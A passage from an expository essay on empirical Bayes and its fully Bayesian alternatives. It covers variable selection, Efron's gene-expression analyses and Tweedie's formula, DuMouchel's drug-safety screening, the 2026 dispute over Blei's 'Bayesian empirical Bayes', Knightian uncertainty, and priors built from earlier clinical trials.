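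The last two columns suggest that the Bayesian and the tuner end up agreeing about θ but not about A. By n = 50 the hierarchical posterior for A has almost reached its final position in all five cases, and in four of them that position is not 4, although Petrone and colleagues describe the posterior as moving slowly towards the oracle value. A single θ is only one draw from the prior, so even knowing it exactly would tell us little about A. The Bayesian and the tuner still agree about θ because, with enough readings of it, A stops affecting their estimates.

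### Choosing variables

An ensemble of parameters supplies information about their shared hyperparameter, but the hyperparameter's estimate can still collapse to a boundary value. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, studied how to decide which of many candidate predictors in a regression have any effect. The usual prior includes each predictor with the same probability p. Fixing p at one half can produce many false positives when there are many candidates. In a simulation with 10 real predictors and 90 of pure noise, it gave ten of the noise predictors a posterior probability above one half. Estimating p from the data reduced that number to zero, as did a uniform hyperprior on p.

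However, if the model with no predictors has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a small margin, the best-fitting p is exactly 0. As with a prior tuned to a single reading, this happens because the marginal likelihood of p is an average, here over the models, and only p = 0 puts all the weight on the best one. Similarly, if the model with every predictor is best, the best-fitting p is 1.

Suppose there are two candidate variables, X and Z, and the marginal likelihoods relative to the empty model are 0.95 for X alone, 0.90 for Z alone and 0.90 for both. The data barely distinguish these models. A uniform hyperprior gives the empty model a posterior probability of 35 per cent and X a 49 per cent chance of having an effect. Empirical Bayes gives the empty model a posterior probability of 100 per cent and X no chance of having an effect.

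Scott and Berger simulated 75,000 data sets at each of four sample sizes, with 14 candidates and a true p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to measure how often the estimated p was exactly 0 or 1. This happened in 16 per cent of data sets with 16 observations and in almost 15 per cent with 60. When they drew p mostly from near 0 and near 1, it happened in nearly half the data sets.

These figures overstate how often empirical Bayes picked the wrong model. With p drawn uniformly, the true model contains none or all of the 14 predictors in 2 data sets out of 15, or 13 per cent. In the more extreme design it does so about 60 per cent of the time. Most of the collapses probably landed on the right model, and Scott and Berger allow for this. They object to treating one model as certain, which 16 observations cannot justify when there are 16,383 others. Petrone and colleagues explain the pattern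 with their oracle argument that, for a fixed set of candidate predictors, the estimated p tends towards the share that truly matter, which is 0 or 1 only if the true model is empty or full.

Scott and Berger fixed p at 0.1 and compared each method's inclusion probabilities with those calculated using the true p. Empirical Bayes had the lower average total error (0.36 versus 0.40), but full Bayes had the lower median (0.27 versus 0.30).

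The methods also differ without any collapse. Scott and Berger applied both to economic growth in 30 countries, with 22 candidate explanations. The five leading candidates had these posterior probabilities of mattering:

| Candidate | Full Bayes | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Being in East Asia | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Share of land in the tropics | 0.727 | 0.653 |
| Life expectancy in 1960 | 0.624 | 0.499 |
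| Coastal population density in the 1960s | 0.518 | 0.379 |
| National income in 1960 | 0.497 | 0.313 |

A researcher who keeps every candidate with a probability above one half would report four causes of growth from the first column and two from the second. The probabilities for all 22 candidates imply that the best-fitting p was about 0.22, whereas p averages about 0.33 in the hierarchical analysis. With only 22 candidates, higher values of p fit nearly as well as the best one, but the plug-in method uses only the best one.

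### Why the gap can persist

More candidates determine p more precisely, but Scott and Berger proved that in some respects this gap never closes, even when the estimate of the hyperparameter converges to its true value.

Their simplest example has k unknowns from a normal prior with variance 1 and unknown mean M, and one reading of each with error variance 1. Empirical Bayes estimates M by the average of the readings. For any single unknown, the plug-in posterior variance is 0.5 and the fully Bayesian one, with a flat hyperprior, is 0.5 + 1/(2k). With a thousand cases the latter is 0.5005, so the two nearly agree. For the average of all thousand unknowns, however, their formulas give a plug-in variance of 0.0005 and a fully Bayesian variance of 0.001. The plug-in method uses the average of the readings both as data and as the prior mean, as if it were a second, independent measurement. This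 is the double use of data that Lindley's objection describes, and here it halves the variance. Adding cases reduces both variances, but the plug-in variance remains half the fully Bayesian one.

More readings of each case bring the plug-in variance for the overall average closer to the correct one. With r readings per case, it is r/(r + 1) of the correct variance, or 91 per cent when r is 10. So having many cases makes statements about each case reliable, but statements about the whole ensemble also need many readings per case.

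Variable selection has a similar gap. With 100 candidate predictors and an estimated inclusion probability p of 0.1, the plug-in prior gives models with exactly ten predictors a total probability of 13 per cent, while a uniform hyperprior gives every model size the same 1 per cent. With 10,000 candidates and the same p, models with exactly 1,000 predictors get 1.3 per cent under the plug-in prior and 0.01 per cent under the uniform hyperprior. The ratio has risen from 13 to 133, in line with the theorem that it grows as the square root of the number of candidates. Scott and Berger note that this has little effect if there are so many observations that one model's marginal likelihood dominates. Otherwise, the very different priors may lead to different results.

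### Models with very many parameters

Estimating a whole curve involves, in principle, infinitely many parameters, and the prior matters at every sample size. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, studied how fast the posterior converges to the true curve in such problems.

How fast the posterior approaches the true curve depends on how much probability the prior puts near that curve. For n observations, ε is the distance at which the prior probability of lying within a fixed multiple of ε of the true curve equals exp(−nε²). For example, if the multiple is 1 and n = 1,000, ε is 0.1 when the prior gives curves within 0.1 of the truth a probability of exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A prior that gives those curves less probability has a larger ε, and its posterior approaches the truth more slowly.

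Rousseau and Szabo proved, under fairly general conditions, that the estimated hyperparameter almost certainly has an ε close to the smallest available. The empirical Bayes posterior and a hierarchical posterior then both close in on the truth at nearly the best speed the family of priors allows. The result covers only speed, and Rousseau and Szabo leave open whether the two posteriors merge strongly.

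The family of priors limits both methods equally. One earlier study fixed the smoothness of the prior and estimated only its overall scale. Adjusting the scale could make up for a wrong choice of smoothness up to a point, but the method converged more slowly than it should have when the true curve was much smoother than the prior assumed. Another study estimated the smoothness itself and came close to the best convergence rate for every degree of smoothness.

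### Adding information from another study

*Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) considers a researcher who has one data set and a summary of another. In its main example, the researcher wants to know which of 1,000 genes are associated with the activity of TGFB, a gene important in colon cancer, and has a list of 172 genes that an experiment linked to TGFB in mice. The empirical Bayes estimates of the inclusion probability were 0.032 for genes on the list and 0.015 for the rest.

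Empirical Bayes gave five genes a posterior probability above one half, compared with four under a hierarchical prior that ignored the mouse list. The probability for the strongest, CILP, was 0.96 instead of 0.86, and the squared correlation between predictions and held-out observations was 0.527 instead of 0.488. The paper calls such gains moderate. Only empirical Bayes used the list, so the gains could come from the list, from estimating the prior, or from both. The simulations separate the two. With 100 observations, 200 variables and highly informative outside data, empirical Bayes found 45 per cent of the real effects and the hierarchical prior 25 per cent. Without the outside data, empirical Bayes found almost exactly as many as the hierarchical prior.

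The paper nevertheless argues that the two approaches differ in principle, because an estimated prior adapts to the data, whereas a hierarchical prior on models is fixed beforehand. What the analyst learns about the hyperparameters cancels out of the posterior for the models. Scott and Berger had described the same cancellation but drawn a milder conclusion. Although the hierarchical prior is fixed, the penalty that applies to an extra predictor depends on how many predictors the data support. With 30 candidates and a uniform hyperprior, adding the first predictor divides a model's prior probability by 30, but adding a tenth divides it by only 2.1.

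According to the paper, the two approaches give different answers when the data do not dominate the prior even in large samples. This can happen when the number of variables grows with the number of observations and one group of variables contains far fewer real effects than another. To avoid collapse, the paper suggests keeping every inclusion probability between 0.001 and 0.999, stopping the maximisation after one step, or adding a weak hyperprior and taking the most probable value. It recommends the last of these, which already includes part of the hierarchical analysis.

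### The conditions for agreement

For a single unknown parameter, the empirical and fully Bayesian answers agree when there are enough observations to make the prior unimportant and no prior in the family puts all its weight on the true value. A statistician should therefore distrust a prior variance estimated from the data as zero.

For a group of related cases, empirical and fully Bayesian answers agree about each case when the group is large and the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak away from the edge of the hyperparameter's range. The eight schools example meets neither condition. For the answers to agree about the group as a whole, there must also be many readings per case.

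In model selection, the empirical and fully Bayesian answers agree when there are enough observations for the data to support one model far more strongly than the rest. If the best model is the one with no predictors or the one with all of them, and its lead is small, empirical Bayes will still give it probability one, while the hierarchical analysis will not.

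## Thousands of parallel cases and the renewed dispute, 2001 to 2026

Robbins's method needs many similar cases, and few studies in the 1950s had them. The microarray, a device from the 1990s that measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, made such studies routine. Efron, Tibshirani and colleagues applied empirical Bayes to an early microarray study in *Empirical Bayes Analysis of a Microarray Experiment* (2001).

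With thousands of cases, estimating the prior adds almost no error. Suppose the true values have a normal prior with variance A, and the readings have an error variance of 1. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that estimating A from N cases then raises the expected squared error by a fraction 2/(N × A). If A is 1, the increase is 20 per cent with ten cases and 0.03 per cent with 6,000.

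### 6,033 genes

Efron's usual example is a study of 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men that measured the activity of 6,033 genes. For each gene, Efron converted the difference between the groups into a z-value, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 if the gene is equally active in both. Forty-nine genes had z-values above 3. If no gene differed between the groups, about 8 would have z-values above 3 by chance, so perhaps a sixth of the 49 are false positives.

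Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg had turned this ratio into a rule in 1995. The statistician chooses a tolerable share of false alarms, say 10 per cent, and lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping the ratio at or below that share. They proved, without using a prior, that for independent z-values the expected share of false alarms on the resulting list is no higher than the chosen share.

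The two-groups model gives the same ratio a Bayesian meaning. It assumes that each gene is "null" (equally active in both groups of men) with probability p₀, and that z-values have density f₀ for null genes and f₁ for the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a gene with z-value z is null is

fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / f(z), where f(z) = p₀f₀(z) + (1 − p₀)f₁(z)

Statisticians call this the local false discovery rate. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, points out that nobody has to specify f₁, because the denominator f is the density of all the z-values together, and 6,033 of them are enough to estimate it. The curve f₀ is the standard normal, and the exact value of p₀ matters little if it is near 1.

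For example, 17 genes have z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. With p₀ at 0.93, Efron expected 2.68 null genes in that range, so each of the 17 has about a 16 per cent probability (2.68/17) of being null. A smooth curve fitted to the whole histogram gives 24 per cent.

Efron would report a gene to the investigators if its local false discovery rate was at most 20 per cent, and 51 genes qualified. If at least nine genes in ten are null, a gene meets this threshold only when its z-value is at least 36 times as probable under f₁ as under f₀. This is much stricter than the customary threshold for a single test, which Efron puts at a ratio of around 3.

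The estimate of p₀ implies that about 422 genes are not null, so the list leaves most of them out. Most of the non-null genes have z-values in the range where null genes outnumber them. Efron expected a repeat of the whole study to produce a different list of about 50 genes, with hardly any overlap.

A prior estimated from all the genes leaves out what biologists know about any one of them. Suppose a gene has a local false discovery rate of 0.40 when the average p₀ is 0.90, but a biologist, before seeing the data, would have given it an even chance of being involved in the disease. Efron's formula then lowers its probability of being null to 0.07. The even chance is a prior opinion in Lindley's sense, and it cannot be estimated from the other genes, however many there are.

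The z-values also determine their own density f much better than they determine the prior behind it. In his 2019 paper, Efron divided every z-value by 1.06, his estimate of the true standard deviation among null genes, and only 22 genes qualified. This small correction raises the expected number of null genes with z-values between 3.1 and 3.3 from 2.7 to about 4.5. Both of Efron's analyses put the null share at 93 or 94 per cent, but in *An Empirical Bayes Optimal Discovery Procedure Based on Semiparametric Hierarchical Mixture Models*, another family of priors fitted to the same genes gives 72 per cent. A gene with a tiny effect has nearly the same distribution of z-values as a null gene, so two priors can classify thousands of genes differently and still predict almost the same histogram.

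### Tweedie's formula

Gene 610 had the largest z-value of the 6,033 genes, 5.29. Because it ranked first, chance probably inflated its z-value, and its true effect (the average z-value it would have if researchers repeated the study many times) is probably smaller. Geneticists call this overestimation the winner's curse.

A formula that Robbins credited to Tweedie corrects for it. Let x be a reading of θ with normal errors of variance V, write φ for the error density, and let g be the prior for θ. The marginal density of x is

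f(x) = ∫ φ(x − θ) g(θ) dθ

Differentiating the normal curve with respect to x multiplies it by (θ − x)/V, so

f′(x) = ∫ [(θ − x)/V] φ(x − θ) g(θ) dθ

Dividing both sides by f(x) turns the integral into a posterior average, (E(θ | x) − x)/V. Rearranging gives

E(θ | x) = x + V × (slope of log f at x)

Like Robbins's formula for counts, this formula does not contain the prior. Differentiating again gives the posterior variance, V × (1 + V × second derivative of log f at x). In the first section's example, f is a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 2, so log f has slope −x/2 and second derivative −1/2. A reading of 2 gives a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, as before.

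Efron's estimate for gene 610 was 4.11, because the fitted log density falls by 1.18 per unit at the observed value of 5.29. If every gene were null, the log density would fall by 5.29 per unit there and the estimate would be zero. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron presents the formula as a general correction for estimates that attract attention because they are large. Geneticists now apply it to studies that test variants across the whole genome, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes.

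### Fitting the marginal or fitting the prior

The formula requires an estimate of the marginal density f. Efron distinguishes f-modelling, which fits a smooth curve directly to the histogram of readings, from g-modelling, which fits a prior and derives f from it.

F-modelling is simple but can give answers that no prior could produce. Suppose twenty readings with an error variance of 1 happen to have a variance of 0.8, and the statistician fits a normal curve with mean 0 and that variance. The slope of log f is then −x/0.8, so Tweedie's formula turns a reading of 2 into an estimate of −0.5, on the other side of zero. The posterior variance is 1 − 1/0.8, or −0.25. The uncapped James–Stein formula overshoots zero in the same way. A more flexible curve can have the right overall variance and still imply a negative posterior variance wherever log f curves downwards more sharply than the log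 of the error density.

Polson and colleagues' main technical objection to Efron's programme is that f-modelling assumes a prior that may not exist. Tweedie's formula holds if the marginal density f comes from a prior, but f-modelling estimates f by fitting a smooth curve to a histogram, and there may be no prior that produces that curve. Polson and colleagues expect failures in the tails and where real effects are rare, which is where people most want help from shrinkage.

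Efron had also found practical problems with f-modelling. For Corbet's butterflies, a smooth curve matched the counts well, but Robbins's formula turned small bumps in the curve into large swings in the estimates. By those estimates, shrinkage would cut the average squared error from 6.60 to 4.27. With a fitted prior, the estimated cut was only to 6.55, which Efron thought more reasonable. In the first section's example of 1,500 unknowns in two clusters, f-modelling added 0.018 to the lowest achievable error of 0.563, more than twice as much as g-modelling did.

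*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) tested several corrections on the prostate data by randomly splitting it 100 times into one part for estimation and another for checking. The Tweedie estimates did substantially worse than most of the others. Splitting leaves fewer men in each part, so the test is harder than the original problem, but it is one of the few that check a method against data it has not already used.

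G-modelling avoids impossible answers because it always starts from a genuine probability distribution. Efron uses a smooth family with about five adjustable parameters, a choice he calls a bet on smoothness, and picks the member with the highest marginal likelihood.

The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate makes no such assumption and is the best-fitting of all possible priors. With a single reading it is the degenerate prior from the first section, but with many readings it spreads over a few points. Efron's 1,500 unknowns lay in the ranges −1.7 to −0.7 and 0.7 to 2.7, and the estimate put weights of about 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33 on the values −1.25, 1.15 and 2.40.

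These three points are adequate for estimating averages but odd as a description of any one case. A new reading of 4 would have a sensible posterior mean of 2.31, but the posterior would give no probability to values above 2.40. Polson and colleagues accept that this method applies Bayes' rule to a genuine prior, but object that the prior's largest point can never lie outside the range of the readings, which makes the method a poor guide to exceptional cases.

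The shape of the fitted prior hardly affects average accuracy. For 3,200 unknowns drawn from a gamma distribution, Efron fitted priors with 5, 20 and 80 parameters. The 80-parameter prior was close to a three-point distribution and looked nothing like the 5-parameter prior. The lowest achievable average error was 0.489, and the three priors exceeded it by 0.008, 0.009 and 0.006, respectively.

### Drugs and side effects

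Drug regulators keep databases of reported side effects, with a count for every pairing of a drug and an event. In 1999 the American statistician William DuMouchel published a way to find the pairings with suspiciously many reports. Polson and colleagues, who otherwise oppose plug-in priors, consider it an exemplary way to pool information across cases.

For each pairing, DuMouchel compared the number of reports n with the number e expected from background rates. He assumed that n has a Poisson distribution with mean λe, where λ is 1 if the drug makes no difference to the reporting rate. The prior for λ is a mixture of two gamma distributions, with five hyperparameters in total. He chose these to maximize the marginal likelihood across all the pairings, then ranked each pairing by the posterior geometric mean of λ.

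To see the mixture's effect, suppose the fitted prior gives 90 per cent of pairings a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 2, and the other 10 per cent a much more spread-out one with mean 5 and shape 0.5. The table shows three pairings, each with 30 times as many reports as expected.

| Reports | Expected reports | Chance of belonging to the spread-out group | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
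| 1 | 0.033 | 27% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 89% | 12.1 |
| 30 | 1 | nearly 100% | 27.3 |

The mixture prior pulls an estimate based on a single report down almost to the ordinary level, because one report is too weak to justify an alarm. It barely changes an estimate based on thirty reports, which are strong evidence, just as the heavy-tailed priors for the batters do little to shrink strong signals.

According to Polson and colleagues, putting a hyperprior on the five numbers gives nearly the same answers in DuMouchel's applications, because the marginal likelihood peaks sharply with thousands of pairings. They say DuMouchel was open about using the plug-in for computational convenience. Regulators and drug companies have used DuMouchel's method for two decades.

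### The whole list or one case

Efron's 2019 paper gives separate names to two purposes of an estimated prior. One, "oracle Bayes", aims for a small total error over the whole set of cases. Efron imagines an oracle who reveals the list of true values without saying which value belongs to which case. Empirical Bayes estimates the distribution of these values from the readings, and the cases need not be related, as in Robbins's compound problem. The unknowns could form two clusters, traffic accidents and flood claims, and the lower total error might still help an actuary plan next year's rates.

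"Finite Bayes" aims to say something about one case by learning from a limited number of others, so those others must be relevant to it. Efron suggests that statisticians' focus on total error may explain Lindley's remark about empirical Bayesians.

In one of Efron's examples, the case of interest has a reading of 5, and 47 of the 50 other readings are lower. The reading alone would give a 50 per cent probability that the true value is above 5. The estimated prior reduces this to 18 per cent and makes 3.8 the most probable value. But the reading is so high that the case might not belong with the others. Efron gives it a 5 per cent chance beforehand of coming from a much broader distribution. The reading raises that chance to 8.8 per cent, and allowing for it raises the probability of a true value above 5 to 21 per cent.

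The choice of comparison cases can matter far more than this. Efron also analysed brain scans comparing six dyslexic children with six other children at 15,443 locations. One location, 60 units from the back of the brain, had a reading of 2.3 after an adjustment for position. The table shows how the estimated effect there depends on which other locations Efron included.

| Locations included | Number | Posterior mean | Chance that the true value exceeds 2.3 |
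|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,443 | 0.56 | 4% |
| 40 to 80 units from the back | 10,462 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 50 to 70 | 5,249 | 1.15 | 11% |
| 55 to 65 | 2,401 | 1.40 | 19% |
| 60 only | 186 | 1.32 | 20% |

The standard error of the posterior mean is 0.04 with all the locations and 0.15 with the smallest set. Using all the locations therefore gives the most precise answer, but possibly to the wrong question. Efron found none of this "very reassuring" and thought relevance was partly a matter for neuroscientists.

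### When precision predicts the true value

Having thousands of cases also doesn't help if the precision of a reading is related to the true value, because the usual method assumes the two are unrelated. Brown had met this problem with the 2005 batting averages. The economist Jiafeng Chen addressed it in a 2022 paper, *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, and found sizeable gains from modelling the relationship when selecting American neighbourhoods with high economic mobility.

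The resulting errors can be large. Suppose 90 per cent of cases have an error variance of 0.04 and true values centred on 0, while the other 10 per cent have an error variance of 1 and true values centred on 3. Within each group, the true values have a variance of 0.25. The usual method gives every case the same prior, with the overall mean of 0.3 and the overall variance of 1.06. It therefore moves the noisy readings about halfway to 0.3, although their true values are near 3.

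| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Readings without shrinkage | 0.136 |
| One prior for all cases | 0.238 |
| Prior mean allowed to differ between the groups | 0.051 |

When a case's true value is related to how precisely it is measured, using one prior for every case can be worse than not shrinking the estimates. Stein's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes equal error variances. Adding cases only makes the estimate of the wrong prior more precise, and a hyperprior does not help unless the model allows for the relationship.

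### Tables, maps and a disputed name

Efron and DuMouchel treated their cases as exchangeable, which is too simple for many data sets. In a table with patients as rows and genes as columns, swapping two patients or two genes should make no difference, but swapping two individual entries would, since it breaks the connection between measurements of the same patient. Wu, Weinstein and Blei extend the method to such data in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (2026).

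They rely on relatives of de Finetti's theorem. For tables, David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved that this weaker symmetry implies a particular structure. The true value in row i and column j behaves as if

θᵢⱼ = g(uᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

where the u, v and w are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row, column and cell, and g is an unknown function that applies to the whole table. The function g takes the place of the prior. Wu and colleagues represent it with a small neural network, choose the version with the highest approximate marginal likelihood, and compute the posterior for each cell as if g were known. For measurements across space or time, they assume instead that shifting every location by the same amount changes nothing. They then estimate how the relationship between two measurements depends on the distance between them.

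They tested the method for tables on simulated data in 60 settings, and it had the lowest error of three empirical Bayes methods in 50 of them. In one setting with 50 rows and 50 columns, its squared error was 10.8 per cent of that of the raw readings. Treating all the cells as exchangeable gave 20.7 per cent, and knowing g would have given 10.6. In nine of the ten settings where it lost, the table had only 20 rows and the exchangeable method won, sometimes narrowly. In the worst of these, the method for tables had an error of 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 for the exchangeable method.

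David Blei, a statistician and computer scientist at Columbia University, was due to present this programme in a lecture at the 2026 Joint Statistical Meetings in Boston. In May 2026, before the lecture, Polson and colleagues published a criticism based on its announcement and on earlier papers. They first object to the name. Deely and Lindley's "Bayes empirical Bayes" averages over a hyperprior, whereas Blei's "Bayesian empirical Bayes" maximises, so they regard the result as another plug-in. They add that the theorems give the form of the prior but no way to estimate it, and that plugging in an estimate of a whole function can make intervals too narrow when the data determine the function poorly.

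The two sides hardly disagree about what the method does. In a version of their paper dated 20 August 2026, Wu and colleagues describe empirical Bayes as Bayesian inference with the distribution over priors "collapsed to a point estimate". They argue that this is justified because the data come from a single g, so the posterior over g should concentrate on it as the data accumulate. They present their work as a continuation of Deely and Lindley's. The open question is whether the posterior has already concentrated in tables of realistic size. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has 400 cells, but only 20 draws of u and 20 of v, so it contains much less information about g than 400 separate cases would. The results for the smallest tables fit this explanation.

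The simulations cannot settle the argument about intervals, because Wu and colleagues score the posterior means by squared error and Polson and colleagues object mainly to the stated uncertainty. A direct test would check how often each method's 95 per cent intervals contain the true values, and compare the plug-in with a version that averages over g.

Polson and colleagues also object to the "population posterior", which Blei and two co-authors introduced in 2015 for data that arrive in a stream. It is the average of the posteriors from many hypothetical data sets. Suppose the true value is 0, the error variance is 1 and the prior is flat. One reading x gives a posterior with mean x and variance 1. Averaged over all possible readings, the posteriors form a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 2. That curve does not describe anyone's uncertainty after seeing a particular reading, and calculating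 it exactly requires already knowing how the data arise. Polson and colleagues accept it as a tool for prediction but want a different name for it.

Finally, they argue that the plug-in no longer saves much work. They list simulation methods that can average over hyperparameters in DuMouchel's model and others, and say that writing down a hyperprior takes negligible effort. The list shows that the calculations are possible, but it includes no timings. They also concede that simulation for their preferred prior, the horseshoe, can converge slowly in large problems, and that many people still estimate its shared scale because a suitable hyperprior is hard to specify. On the other side, each fit of Wu and colleagues' method to a table of 251 patients and 226 genes took about five minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

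### Few cases and rare effects

Efron used Laird and Louis's bootstrap to compare the plug-in prior with a version that allows for estimation error. The corrected prior was 55 per cent wider with 15 cases, 27 per cent wider with 50 and 11 per cent wider with 100. From 400 cases upwards, the two widths differed by no more than 4 per cent. Lindley's complaint about using the data twice therefore matters little in practice for a statement about one ordinary case among thousands.

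The objection has more force in another part of Blei's programme, which corrects observational studies for bias. Researchers collect calibration studies, in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any apparent effect must be bias. They fit a normal distribution to these biases and use it to adjust a new study of an unknown effect. Polson and colleagues warn that the intervals will be too narrow if there are few calibration studies. If sampling error in all the studies is negligible, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true effect about 82 per cent of the time with five calibration studies and about 94 per cent of the time with fifty.

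Rare effects can cause the same difficulty in a very large data set, because most of the cases carry no information about the part of the prior that matters. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019), by Nikolaos Ignatiadis and Stefan Wager, uses the prostate data to give 90 per cent confidence intervals for the posterior mean of a gene's effect and for the probability that the effect has the opposite sign to the z-value. Even with 6,033 genes, the intervals are much wider for the probability than for the mean.

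The horseshoe prior allows for rare effects by giving each case its own scale in addition to one shared by all cases. The shared scale pulls most estimates close to zero, while a large individual scale lets the estimate for an exceptional case stay near its observed value. For gene 610, whose z-value is 5.29, *Shrinkage with Robustness* (2020) reports an estimate of 4.89 under the horseshoe and a range from 4.58 to 5.00 under seven priors of this general type, all above Efron's 4.11. The horseshoe estimate and Efron's differ by 0.78 standard errors, and we cannot tell from the other genes which is closer to the truth, because hardly any of them have z-values that large.

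## Questions with no sample of similar cases: deep uncertainty, 1921 to 2026

Hardly any of the 6,033 genes resembled gene 610, but the researchers had at least measured the others with the same device. Some questions have no such sample. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe an investor, Mary, who is considering a beach resort whose profits depend on how far the climate warms and the sea rises. Empirical Bayes needs many comparable cases, but Mary has only one globe, and its future warming has not happened yet. The evidence about earlier warmings is indirect, and conditions now differ from those of the past.

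### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know or can calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

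Economists often call Knight's uncertainty ambiguity. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, an online textbook chapter, uses the word more narrowly to mean not knowing what weights to give alternative probability models, and uses "misspecification" for unknown flaws in the models themselves. Since a prior is a set of weights on models or parameter values, a person who faces ambiguity in this sense has no prior.

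The term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. Sniedovich (2022), in *The rise and rise of voodoo decision making*, quotes a definition that Robert Lempert and colleagues gave in 2003. Under this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities of key parameters, or how to value the outcomes. The definition includes disagreement, which Savage's theory does not resolve, because two governments may each have a coherent prior about sea levels and still not share the same one.

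### Ellsberg's urns

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) describes a version with two urns that contain only black and white balls. You have counted the balls in one urn, and exactly half are black. You know nothing about the mixture in the other. Many people would rather bet on the urn they have counted, whether the winning colour is black or white.

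No single prior allows someone to prefer the known urn both for a bet on black and for a bet on white. That person would have to think black and white were each more probable in the known urn than in the unknown one. But the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn, so they cannot both be higher in the known one.

A Bayesian can still represent the difference between the urns. If the prior for the share of black balls in the unknown urn is uniform, the probability of drawing black is one half for both urns. After a black ball is drawn and put back, the probability of drawing another from the same urn rises to two thirds for the unknown urn and stays at one half for the known one. Ignorance therefore affects how much the person learns but not the first bet, which depends only on the prior's average. Ellsberg's followers think it should affect the first bet too.

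Experiments have repeatedly found the preference for the known urn, but Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

If a supplier sold a thousand such urns and a statistician drew a few balls from each, the statistician could use Robbins's methods to estimate how the share of black balls varies, and the bet would then involve ordinary risk. With one urn, the statistician has to find similar cases elsewhere or do without them.

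### Priors from earlier studies

The nearest substitute for an ensemble is a collection of earlier studies that somebody judges relevant. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used a very broad collection: the main results of 23,551 randomized trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They divided each estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value. The z-value is the true effect divided by the standard error, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, plus a normal error with variance 1. They fitted a mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero, to the z-values, then subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve to remove the error. This gave them an estimated prior for the signal-to-noise ratio of a randomized trial.

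It implies that the median trial had only a 13 per cent chance of detecting its treatment's true effect at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers normally plan for an 80 or 90 per cent chance, but treatments often have smaller effects than they hope. It also implies that an estimate that just reaches significance is typically 1.7 times the size of the true effect.

The prior corrects for this by shrinking weak results by a larger proportion than strong ones. An estimate 1 standard error from zero shrinks to 0.55 standard errors, one at 2 to 1.27, and one at 5 only to 4.27. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of two ways to guide the treatment of septic shock, the death rate under the new method was 0.75 times that under the old one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 1.02. After shrinkage, the ratio is 0.84 and the interval runs from 0.62 to 1.07. The probability that the new method reduces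 deaths is 91 per cent, compared with 96 per cent under a flat prior.

The calculation does not use the disease, the treatment or the number of patients, so it treats ANDROMEDA-SHOCK as exchangeable with every other randomized trial in the database. Van Zwet and colleagues present it as an addition to other analyses, and they expect Bayesians to want a more specific prior. They warn that Cochrane probably contains too many successes, because researchers publish favourable results more readily. Typical trials may therefore be even weaker than the prior implies.

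A later paper, *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, tests the method using Cochrane's grouping of trials of the same treatment. It found that the usual estimates were considerably too optimistic among significant results. In *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), on Gelman's blog, van Zwet puts the gain in mean squared error at about a factor of two, roughly what a trial would gain by doubling its sample. The four fitted curves imply a smaller reduction, just under 30 per cent averaged over all trials, so the larger figure presumably comes from a different comparison.

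Earlier studies can also show how much treatment effects usually vary between hospitals and countries, which a single trial cannot measure. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, estimated the usual variation from 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses, so that a researcher with one trial can allow for it. Without that allowance, the researcher would understate the uncertainty about the treatment's effect elsewhere.

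### What regulators accept

With thousands of trials, the main doubt about an estimated prior is its relevance, as it was for Clemente and the other batters. Drug regulators focus on this doubt. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which discusses priors from earlier trials of the same drug, from adults when the new patients are children, and from related diseases. One precedent is Rebyota, which prevents repeated infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial used data from an earlier, smaller trial, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

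Under the draft, companies should fix the prior in the trial's protocol, explain why the earlier patients and outcomes are comparable, and show that they did not select only favourable studies. They should also simulate what would happen if the new data contradicted the prior. This follows Lindley's order, in which the prior is settled before the data arrive.

But a company may also fix a rule in advance that lets the new data determine how much the old data count. Suppose a drug's benefit in adults was 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and a small trial in children has a standard error of 2. The table compares three ways of using the adult result.

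| Prior for children | Estimate if the children's trial shows 4 | Estimate if it shows −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult result at full weight | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Adult result at a quarter of its weight | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Even mixture of the adult result and a vague prior | 4.0 | −1.4 |

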